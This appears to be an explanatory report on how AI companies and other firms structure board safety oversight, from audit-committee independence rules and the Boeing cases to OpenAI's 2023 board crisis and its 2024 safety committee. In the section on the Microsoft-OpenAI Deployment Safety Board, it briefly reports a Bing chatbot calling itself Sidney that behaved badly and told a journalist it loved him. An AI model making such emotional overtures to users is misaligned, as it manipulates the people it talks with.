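# Board safety committees at AI companies and the proposal for an AI information-sharing and analysis centre

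## How boards oversee risk, and what makes a committee independent

A board safety committee is a group of company directors who oversee, on behalf of the full board, the risk of harm from the company's products and operations. Boeing formed one after two of its airliners crashed. OpenAI formed one in May 2024 and that September described it as an independent oversight committee of its board. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was evaluating an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for the AI industry, through which companies could warn one another of threats. Both ideas come from older industries and now figure in arguments about how to govern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

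Almost any company can call a committee independent, but its actual independence depends on who picks the members, what they see, whom they can hire, and what happens when they disagree with the chief executive. Corporate law and stock-exchange rules have addressed these matters for decades, mostly to ensure honest financial reporting.

### What a board does and what it delegates

Shareholders of a US corporation elect directors, who as a board hold legal authority over the company. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves strategy and large transactions, and monitors how executives handle risk, while the executives usually make the daily decisions. Under the commentary in the New York Stock Exchange's listing manual, the chief executive and senior management are responsible for assessing and managing risk, and directors discuss the policies that govern how they do it.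 A director overseeing safety at an AI company would ask who tested the models, what the results were, and whether anyone took them into account before the release, rather than test the models herself.

Boards do much of this work through committees. Under the law of Delaware, where a large share of big US companies incorporate, a board may give a committee nearly any of its own powers. The exceptions are changing the bylaws and approving a merger or any other step on which the statute gives shareholders a vote. Within those limits, a committee's powers depend on the resolution or charter that sets it up. One safety committee may have the final word on whether a product ships, while another may only hear presentations and make recommendations, and their companies can describe both roles as "oversight". The full board can usually amend the charter or replace the members, so a committee's authority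 is insecure if the board answers to management.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose stated in its charter and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both PBCs. This form gives directors legal protection if they delay a profitable product for safety reasons, but it does little to make them do so, because members of the public cannot sue to enforce the balance. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue, and they must hold at least 2% of the stock or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth.

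Nonprofit control goes further because a nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general can enforce that duty. If the nonprofit can also elect and remove a company's directors, it can replace a board that neglects the purpose. How effective this power is depends on whether different people sit on the two boards and on what the nonprofit's directors learn about the company. Control by a parent also has a drawback. When one holder has more than half the votes for a listed company's board, NYSE rules do not require the company to have a majority of independent directors or independent nominating and pay committees. The rules still require an independent audit committee.

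### The audit committee as a model

The audit committee consists of the directors who oversee a company's accounts and its outside auditor, and US law defines its independence in more detail than that of any other committee. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 301 of the Act led the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, to adopt Rule 10A-3 on 1 April 2003, according to Feiman, Gordon and colleagues. The rule bars stock exchanges from listing a company whose audit committee does not meet its requirements. If a company has no audit committee, the whole board counts as one and every director must meet the independence requirements, according to Mondaq.

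eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees* requires every member of the audit committee to sit on the board. Members may not accept any consulting, advisory or other fee from the company except pay for board work. Nor may they be affiliates, meaning people who control the company or are under common control with it. The ban on fees also covers payments to a member's spouse or minor child, or to a law firm, bank or consultancy that serves the company and has the member as a partner.

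Then come the powers, which are the more instructive part for anyone designing a safety committee:

- The committee itself appoints, pays and oversees the outside auditor, and settles disputes between the auditor and management. The auditor reports to the committee directly.
- It sets up a procedure for complaints about accounting, with a confidential and anonymous route for employees.
- It may engage its own lawyers and other advisers whenever it thinks it needs them.
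- The company must pay for all this, and the committee decides how much is appropriate.

Under NYSE rules, a director is independent only if the board determines that she has no material relationship with the company. Some facts rule a director out regardless of the board's view. She is not independent if, within the past three years, she has been an employee of the company or a close relative has been one of its executive officers. The same applies if she or a close relative received more than $120,000 in direct pay from the company during any twelve months of that period, excluding directors' fees and pensions. Further bars apply to people with ties to the audit firm, executives who sit on each other's pay committees, and employees of a business whose annual trade with the company exceeds $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue, whichever is greater.

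The last threshold can allow large business ties. An employee of a supplier with revenue of $10 billion would meet it even if the supplier did $150 million of business with the company, since 2% of $10 billion is $200 million. The board would still have to judge whether the relationship was material, but it would be judging a fellow director. Shareholdings are a larger problem. According to the exchange's commentary, owning even a significant amount of stock does not by itself prevent a director from being independent, because the concern is independence from management. That makes sense for overseeing accounts, because an owner wants to know the true profit. But a safety committee has to resist pressure to release a product early when the release is worth a lot of money, and a director with a large stake feels that pressure as much as any executive does.

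The exchange also requires the committee to have at least three members, all able to read accounts and one with financial expertise. The committee must publish its charter, report regularly to the full board, and meet separately with management, the internal auditors and the outside auditor, on the theory that people raise problems more readily when their bosses are not in the room. The company must maintain an internal audit function, so that some employees are responsible for finding issues for the committee to review.

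These rules do not bind privately held companies, and a company that goes public gets time to comply. Under NYSE rules, it needs one independent audit committee member on the day of listing, a majority within 90 days of the effective date of its registration, and a fully independent committee within a year. The rules give the committee no direct power to stop the business. It has indirect leverage because it controls the relationship with the auditor, and a listed company cannot file proper annual accounts without an auditor's report. An AI company needs no equivalent document to release a model unless a law or its own policy requires one.

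The evidence on whether independent committees improve anything is mixed. April Klein's *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management* (2002) examined 692 annual observations of large US companies from 1992 and 1993. Companies whose audit committees had a majority of independent directors showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings, but Klein found no comparable gain from making the committee fully independent, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act later required. *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements* (2004), by Lawrence Abbott, Susan Parker and Gary Peters, compared 88 companies that had to correct their published accounts in the 1990s with 88 similar companies that did not. Restatements were less common where the committee was fully independent and met at least four times a year. Roberta Romano, a legal scholar and critic of the Act, reviewed sixteen studies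 in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) and concluded that most did not support requiring full independence.

These findings are all correlations. Well-run companies may simply choose independent directors, so the committee may be a result of good management rather than a cause of it. The studies also measure the quality of accounts, which an outside professional checks every year against settled standards. No such standards exist for the safety of an AI model. The evidence mildly supports having a mostly independent committee that meets often, but gives very little support to the idea that making every member independent is enough on its own.

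### What the law asks of directors

Stock-exchange rules specify how a company must set up its audit committee. For other risks, directors of Delaware companies have a more general duty of oversight, which goes back to a 1996 decision about Caremark, a healthcare company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors for referring patients. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to see that information about legal compliance reaches them. Under a later decision, *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors breach the duty by completely failing to set up any system of reporting and controls, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. In either case they must have acted in bad faith, and even gross carelessness is not enough.

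Shareholders usually bring such claims on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. To get past the first stage, they must allege specific facts showing that the board cannot fairly decide whether to sue. The court assumes for the moment that those facts are true. Almost everything known about the duty comes from rulings at this stage, so the accounts of what directors did or failed to do are mostly allegations that were never tested at trial.

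For two decades the claims nearly always failed. Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, allowed one to proceed in a case about Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker. Inspectors had repeatedly found faults in its plants since 2009, including condensation dripping into cartons and open containers of ingredients. Tests for listeria, a bacterium that can kill, came back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Management knew about these problems but the board did not, according to the complaint. The minutes for 2014 mention sanitation once, when an executive told the directors that an outside audit had gone well. In February 2015 the board met six days after Texas health officials had notified the company of listeria in its products, but did not discuss it. Three people died, and Blue Bell recalled all its products.

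Blue Bell's board allegedly had no food safety committee, no regular time on its agenda for the subject, and no rule requiring management to pass on safety reports. The Delaware Supreme Court held that these facts, if true, amounted to bad faith. The directors argued that the company had safety manuals, commissioned audits and underwent government inspection. Chief Justice Strine replied that this showed only that management followed routine requirements, not that directors had tried to inform themselves. A court could make the same objection to an AI company's published safety policy if only executives handle it.

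The opinion also shows that personal ties can cast doubt on a director's independence. One Blue Bell director, W. J. Rankin, had been the company's finance chief until 2014. The chief executive's father had hired Rankin in 1981 and promoted him, and the family had led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a university building after him. A former finance chief passes the stock exchange's employment test three years after he retires. The court instead asked whether Rankin could decide impartially whether to sue the chief executive, and found reason to doubt it.

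The next case concerned Boeing, after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Zurn (2021), in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach, the missing system and the ignored warning. None of the board's five committees had a charter that mentioned airplane safety. The audit committee handled risk in general but never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX between the plane's development and its grounding. Engineers had an internal safety review board, but it had no link to the directors, according to CaseBriefsCo's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The judge also accepted, for that stage of the case, that the board had lied in public about whether and how it monitored the plane's safety, a passage JD Supra highlights. She dismissed the claims against individual executives,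 as Fortune (2021) reported, but allowed the case against the board to proceed.

Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, payable to the company, and a set of reforms. Boeing now had an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, and a new internal safety organisation reported to both that committee and the chief engineer. At least three directors had to have expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety, and the chief executive could no longer chair the board. This formal structure is close to what many people want from an AI company.

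### What Boeing's safety committee changed

The record of what the committee then did is unusually full because a second accident led to a second lawsuit. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member suffered minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug's four retaining bolts to repair some rivets, and nobody had put the bolts back. No one on the job that day had experience with door plugs, and the workers closed this one without an inspection or any record that they had opened it.

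*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) describes a board very different from Boeing's board in 2018. Directors discussed airplane safety at every meeting. The Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It received a running register of risks and reports on in-service incidents, the system employees use to raise concerns, and matters needing special attention. Boeing aimed to tell directors of a serious event within 24 hours where practicable. The committee met within a day of the blowout, met twice more the following week, and planned for some of its members to join an inspection of the factory.

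Directors therefore knew far more than before, but it is much harder to see what changed in the factory as a result. One recurring problem was "stamping", in which workers certify a step as complete when it is not. Management had a corrective plan, new training and an analysis of root causes, but reported in 2023 that the rate had held steady since 2021 and that its efforts had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Reports to the committee in June 2023 showed that the rate of rework, the repair of earlier defects, was rising. The annual compliance reports recorded that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had sent letters of investigation, but the shareholders could not show that directors knew what the letters were about. A plea agreement that Boeing later filed with prosecutors referred to numerous FAA actions since 2019 over the company's policy on removing parts,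 and the door-plug crew had failed to make removal records.

After the blowout, an FAA audit listed 97 alleged instances of noncompliance at Boeing and its supplier. The FAA also imposed the firmest limit on production when it froze the planned expansion of 737 MAX output on 24 January, in effect capping it at 38 aircraft a month. Boeing's management had postponed production increases before, and it paused work at the factory the next day. The court's long account of the safety committee describes reports, reviews and meetings, but no occasion on which the committee held up production against management's wishes.

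In August 2026 the judge dismissed the second suit in full. She held that the reports to the board were at most yellow flags and that management had been responding to them. Many of the reports concerned ordinary business risk, on which courts defer to directors, rather than violations of law. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) presents the decision as a demonstration of "the Value of Engaged Board Oversight". The decision does show that value for directors who fear being sued, but the value for passengers is less clear. The committee may have prevented accidents, but the case offers no way to tell, since the court was asked only whether directors had acted in bad faith.

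The Delaware decisions therefore push companies to set up a committee, a schedule and a flow of documents, but put little pressure on boards to give the committee power or to make sure that the documents lead to action. The pressure is weaker still when a dangerous activity is legal, because the duty of oversight applies most strongly to breaches of law, and an AI developer's safety promises may be only company policy.

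### Six conditions for independence

A usable definition of independence has to require more than the courts do. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, 2023) covers similar questions for AI oversight bodies. It divides the design of such a body into its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making (including whether decisions bind the company) and resources. Combined with the audit rules and the Delaware cases, these categories yield six conditions.

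| Condition | Test | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Is every member free of management roles, of company money beyond board pay, and of close ties to executives? | A Blue Bell director owed his career to the chief executive's family. |
| Appointment and removal | Can members be chosen, and keep their seats, against management's wishes? | Until October 2019 Boeing's chief executive also chaired the board that supervised him. |
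| Access to information | Does bad news reach the committee without management deciding whether to send it? | Blue Bell's directors heard of one good audit in a year of ten positive listeria tests. |
| Power to stop | Can the committee delay or halt a project or release over management's objection? | Boeing's safety committee read about persistent defects; the regulator capped production. |
| Own resources | Can the committee hire experts and staff without asking management for the money? | A former Boeing director said the board had no tools to oversee safety. |
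| Disclosure | Can outsiders find out what the committee may do and what it has done? | Boeing's board, on the facts alleged in 2021, misled the public about its safety monitoring. |

The audit committee does well on most of these conditions. Rule 10A-3 covers membership and resources thoroughly, and the complaints procedure and separate meetings partly meet the need for information. Exchange rules add independent nomination of directors and a published charter. The power to stop has no good precedent in accounting. For a frontier developer, it means the authority to delay or halt the training or release of a model. Even if the charter grants this authority, members may have less of it in practice if they have never used it and would have to overrule a chief executive days before a launch, relying on slides that the chief executive's own staff prepared.

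The conditions also depend on one another. Blue Bell's board had the authority to shut a plant but did not know that it should. Boeing's later committee had expert, independent members and received many documents, but the defects continued. Membership is the easiest condition to announce and for outsiders to check, which is probably why companies mention it first. Membership rules can also undermine the other conditions. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have recently worked for a developer or own shares in one, so a strict rule on ties may produce an independent committee that cannot understand its briefings.

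Even a committee that met all six conditions would see inside only one company. An ISAC is a member organisation through which companies in a single sector, such as banking or electricity, warn each other about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they exploit. Members sometimes also share near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. The US government began encouraging sectors to set up such centres in 1998. An ISAC has no authority over its members and cannot block releases, but it lets a company that has been attacked tell its competitors what to look for before the same thing happens to them.

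## Early oversight bodies at AI companies, 2014 to 2023

AI companies experimented with safety oversight for a decade before OpenAI set up its safety committee, mostly through bodies outside the board of directors. Google agreed to an ethics board when it bought DeepMind, and later appointed a council of outside experts. Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint board to review models before release. Anthropic gave a trust the right to elect some of its directors. OpenAI relied on the board itself, which could dismiss the chief executive. The board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned to the job within five days.

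### Google's ethics board and advisory council

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. According to Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*, the sellers reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the deal. Within two weeks, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on the board. They could not tell whether it was a basic precaution or a last attempt to prevent human extinction.

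Outsiders learned little more about the board. Three years later, the Guardian reported that the public had first heard of it through a leak. Senior DeepMind staff had since confirmed that it existed and cited it as a sign of their leadership on ethics, but the company would not name the members, describe their discussions or confirm that they had ever met. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes one meeting, which Musk hosted at SpaceX in 2015 and which his chief of staff remembered as worthless.

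The Economist reported in 2019 that the board owned any AGI DeepMind might create, according to a May 2021 article in The Verge. By that month, the Wall Street Journal's reporter was describing a different arrangement, in which a council made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work. With no published charter or list of members, outsiders could not check whether the original board had ever used any power it had, and Google could have let the board lapse without anyone noticing.

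Google was much more open about its second attempt, which lasted nine days. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, named the eight members of the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). They included a privacy researcher, a philosopher, a former US deputy secretary of state, the head of a drone company and the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The members were to meet four times that year, advise on matters such as facial recognition, and publish a summary of their discussions.

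Within a week, the privacy researcher, Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew, saying the council was not the "right forum" (Mobile World Live). Thousands of Google employees backed a petition to remove the Heritage president over her comments about transgender people and immigration (Becker's Hospital Review, *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*). The drone executive's presence also revived worries about military uses of AI (Inquirer, *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board*, 2019). Google closed the council on 4 April.

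The dispute was only about the council's membership, not its powers, which were slight. Google had picked every member and had no obligation to follow their advice. Even a council with less contentious members would have failed most of the six conditions for independence. The staff who forced Google to reverse its decision within days had no formal oversight role. OpenAI's employees later had a similar influence on its directors.

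### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board was more usefully placed, because it reviewed models before they reached users. In an October 2023 account of its safety policies, Microsoft wrote that the partners had set up the process in 2021. They defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to go through a review before its first release or its use in a further product. Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models reviewed.

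Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found from users' complaints that, by November 2022, people in India were already talking to a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine that called itself Sidney and behaved badly. Microsoft publicly announced the new Bing three months later, and soon afterwards the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him.

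Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* describes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. The reporters concluded that the Indian test ran on the unreleased GPT-4, that OpenAI had advised against it, and that Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Business Today's *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (2023).

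The complaints from 2022 are good evidence that a public test took place. The claim that Microsoft skipped the review relies on the journalists' sources. Both this claim and Microsoft's statement that GPT-4 went through the process could be true, since the review could have come after the Indian test and before the wider launch.

If the reporting is right, the board could stop a release only while both companies chose to respect its decisions. Its authority came from an agreement between two partners who also competed for customers, and no outsider could enforce that agreement. By several accounts, OpenAI's directors did not learn of the episode quickly, as they should have, and this became one of their grievances against Altman.

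### What researchers recommended

While companies improvised, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank in Oxford, were asking what AI developers could copy from older industries. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes a model common in banking. The teams that build and sell products manage the risks they create, risk and compliance specialists help and challenge them, and internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisations followed the model. Schuett found no mention of the model in the big technology companies' filings, although they had internal auditors, and no public sign of it at the smaller AI labs.

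Schuett acknowledged that the main argument for the model was its popularity. He found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Some research covered internal audit alone, including a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinationals in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units. Perceived risk is a weak measure, since an audit may reassure managers without reducing the actual risk. Critics of the model had also pointed out that risk specialists may see only what the product teams choose to show them.

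*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposed internal audit to give directors a more accurate picture than they get from executives. The auditors could provide this because they would be independent of senior management, and employees could take concerns to them. But audits slow the work down, executives can capture the auditors, and the auditors may lack the skill to spot a bad practice. A follow-up, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), covered practical matters such as how much technical access auditors need and how often they should audit.

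*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023), from the same group, sets out a five-part scheme for designing an ethics board and examines the trade-offs of each choice. The scheme supplied some of the categories behind the six conditions. An external board with its own legal identity can sign a contract that makes its decisions binding, and its members have less to fear from management. But it will struggle to learn what is happening inside the company, and few companies will agree to one. An internal board learns more, but management or the directors can disband it whenever they like.

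"How to design an AI ethics board" notes that an external board cannot force a company to follow even a binding decision, and that the worst legal consequence of defiance is liability for breach of contract. The paper identifies only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funded it several years in advance through a trust, so that the company could not use the budget as leverage. Members of a board that can only advise can still resign in public. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes police equipment, resigned in 2022 after the company announced taser-equipped drones for schools without consulting them. Axon replaced the board with one that comments on a limited number of products.

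*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey run between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The researchers invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, and 51 replied, 25 of whom worked at AI labs. One statement was that labs should have a board risk committee, which they defined as a permanent committee of directors overseeing risk management. Respondents could skip some of the statements, and 37 answered this one. Thirty agreed, two strongly disagreed, one was neutral and four did not know. The average score was 1.4 on a scale from −2 to 2. As far as the researchers could tell from public information, no lab had such a committee.

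The 81% agreement with the statement about the committee was below the 85% average for all 50 statements. The researchers suspected that abstract wording had made agreement easy, and they had chosen the invitees themselves from a small field they knew well. The statement also left out the hard questions of who would appoint the committee and whether it could stop anything. The survey is good evidence that the idea was uncontroversial among specialists by mid-2023, but little evidence of what kind of committee they wanted.

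Of the 38 experts who considered whether labs should share threat intelligence and details of security incidents with one another, 35 agreed and none disagreed. The experts were much less sure that labs should notify each other before deploying a powerful model; that statement had the lowest average score of all 50, at 0.4.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, focused on who appoints the directors. In September 2023 it presented a structure that Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as an experiment. Five trustees with no financial interest in the company hold a special class of shares that are worth very little but carry the right to elect and remove directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the arrangement, the trustees would at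 first elect one of five directors, then a second and a third as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that they would elect a majority of the board within four years.

Anthropic expected its board to make the important decisions and wanted most directors to answer to someone other than investors when making them. Being a public benefit corporation did not achieve this, because only stockholders could elect, remove or sue directors. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust therefore acts as an additional stockholder with the same public purpose as the company. The trustees do not review models.

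Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees elect later ones after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Terms last one year. The trustees receive advance notice of certain major actions and can request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company can refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential data or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. The trustees have better information rights than Google's council had, although they need to know what information to request.

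The most disputed provision lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Morley and colleagues defended the provision as a failsafe for a novel structure and noted that the required majority would grow over time.

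A self-perpetuating group of trustees with no check on it could seriously damage a company, and new legal structures are rarely right the first time. These are good reasons for a failsafe, but stockholders would most want to use it when safety and profit seriously conflict. How much protection the Trust offers depends on the size of the required majority and on how many investors would have to combine to reach it. Anthropic's announcement gave neither figure.

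### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a commercial company in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled that company and chose its own successors. Its directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat and no vote on the board's members, which left the board unusually independent for a company this valuable.

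In November 2023 the board had six members. Three were executives: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and board chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Three more directors had left earlier that year, and the remaining members had not agreed on replacements. Removing Altman took four votes, so the three outsiders all needed to agree and Sutskever needed to join them.

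On Friday 17 November, the board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as a director. It said, without giving examples, that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with the board, which hindered its ability to do its job, according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

Toner gave examples in May 2024 on the TED AI Show, a podcast. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) adds that Altman told the directors the joint safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. Hagey also writes that the directors heard about the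 Indian test when an employee stopped one of them after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. OpenAI's lead counsel disputes the allegations about the test, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*.

Much of the board's evidence came from management. Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the three outside directors had asked him for a memo on Altman's conduct. The 52-page memo relied heavily on screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The board used it in place of an audit team or investigator of its own, so the case against Altman depended on two executives who would have to keep working with his supporters.

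### How the dismissal came undone

Murati became interim chief executive on the Friday. Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal only just before the public did. Brockman resigned within hours, and several senior researchers followed. Over the weekend investors pressed for Altman's return, but they could not outvote the directors. Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been preparing to lead a purchase of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

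On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to join the two men at Microsoft unless the directors resigned, and more than 700 of about 770 eventually signed. The employees wrote that Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Sutskever also signed and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

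Microsoft's offer gave the employees somewhere to go together, which meant the directors might be left in formal control of a company with almost no staff. Late on Tuesday 21 November, the directors agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman stayed off the board for the time being, and Altman accepted an investigation. Microsoft soon received a non-voting observer seat.

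### What the law firm found

A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of their report (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024).

According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, the old board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down. The directors had acted within their broad discretion, and their public statement had accurately described their decision and reasons. But they had acted quickly, without notifying key stakeholders in advance, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. According to the summary, his conduct "did not mandate removal". O'Brien and Hadero reported that Taylor told reporters the old board had acted in good faith but had not foreseen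 some of the instability that followed.

According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale also found that the directors had not acted because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or partners. Taylor and Summers relied on this finding in The Economist in May 2024, in response to criticism from Toner and McCauley. They added that ChatGPT had started as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

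WilmerHale's finding is a fair response to the idea that the directors had discovered a dangerous product. It is a much weaker response to Toner's complaint, which was about what Altman told the board, because WilmerHale's list does not include the board. Directors who cannot rely on what they are told about safety reviews may be unable to oversee safety, even if they have no particular product to object to.

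Criticism of the old board's methods is well founded. The board had no public explanation ready and had not prepared Microsoft or the staff. Sutskever himself testified that the process was rushed, and attributed this to the directors' inexperience. Toner has defended the secrecy by saying that Altman would have done everything in his power to undermine the directors if he had known their plans. She may have been right, but secrecy also kept them from testing their evidence or finding allies. Nobody can say whether a fuller explanation would have changed the outcome. Loyalty to Altman, the pending share sale and anger at the board's silence all led employees to support him.

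Boeing's safety committee received regular reports, but there is no record that it halted production against management's wishes. OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive at short notice, but they lacked regular reports and built their case from a colleague's memo and chance conversations. In practice, they also needed the consent of people who had no vote.

After the review, Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 alongside three new directors. OpenAI also announced a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and additional board committees, of which it named only a mission and strategy committee.

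## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in 2024

In May 2024, two months after Altman rejoined the board, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. They had led Superalignment, the long-term safety research team that OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways of keeping AI systems under human control once they surpass human abilities. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) quoted Leike's complaint that the company had neglected "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". Leike also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

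The same month, OpenAI was criticised for its exit agreements. Time reported that the company had asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised it. OpenAI later said that it had never enforced these terms and would remove them. Until then, the agreements discouraged public criticism from people who knew the company's safety work at first hand.

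### A committee with the chief executive on it

On 28 May, less than two weeks after the Superalignment team ended, OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Four directors led it (OpenAI, 2024): Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman, and Altman. The other five members were employees: chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the heads of four teams, Aleksander Madry (preparedness), Lilian Weng (safety systems), John Schulman (alignment) and Matt Knight (security). Altman and his subordinates therefore held six of the nine seats. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, became the tenth member when he joined the board in June.

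The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was to evaluate and develop OpenAI's safety processes over 90 days. The company had just begun training its next frontier model (Axios, *OpenAI adds new safety committee as it begins training next big model*, 2024), so the committee was examining safeguards for a model already in training.

IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024) predicted that the committee would do little to satisfy critics, and SiliconANGLE relayed the concern that a panel of insiders might provide little or no independent oversight. That criticism is right if the committee was meant to provide oversight, but the heads of the relevant teams were sensible members if it was meant to spend three months fixing procedures, since they knew where the procedures were weak. OpenAI gave both jobs to one committee, so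 the people who ran the safeguards were also judging them.

Schulman left the company in early August, as Fortune (2024) reported, with about three weeks of the review left. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board that month. The 90-day review ended on 26 August, the full board considered the results, and OpenAI published them on 16 September. In May it had promised to share only the recommendations that the board adopted, so the public would not have heard about any that the directors rejected.

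The published results included a new committee. Altman, Taylor and the staff members stepped down, Kolter became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, interpreted Altman's departure as a response to concerns about conflicts of interest. OpenAI presented the departure as the committee's own first recommendation, which would mean Altman took part in a review that recommended removing him.

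### What the mandate covers

OpenAI published no charter with the announcement. Outsiders knew of the committee's powers only from a few sentences in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).

The committee would oversee "the safety and security processes guiding OpenAI's model development and deployment". This remit is broad because it covers both development and deployment, but overseeing a process does not necessarily give a committee a say over individual models.

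Company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for "major model releases". OpenAI did not define "major" or say who would decide which releases qualified. The leaders giving the briefings would also be the people who wanted to launch the product.

The committee would receive regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, and on monitoring after release. These could be more useful than a briefing just before launch, since a director who reads a series of reports can notice a worsening trend or a missing test. OpenAI did not say how often the reports would come or who would write them. It also promised "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. These meetings are the best source of information in the mandate if directors can speak to those employees without executives present, but they add little to the briefings if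 executives choose the representatives and sit in.

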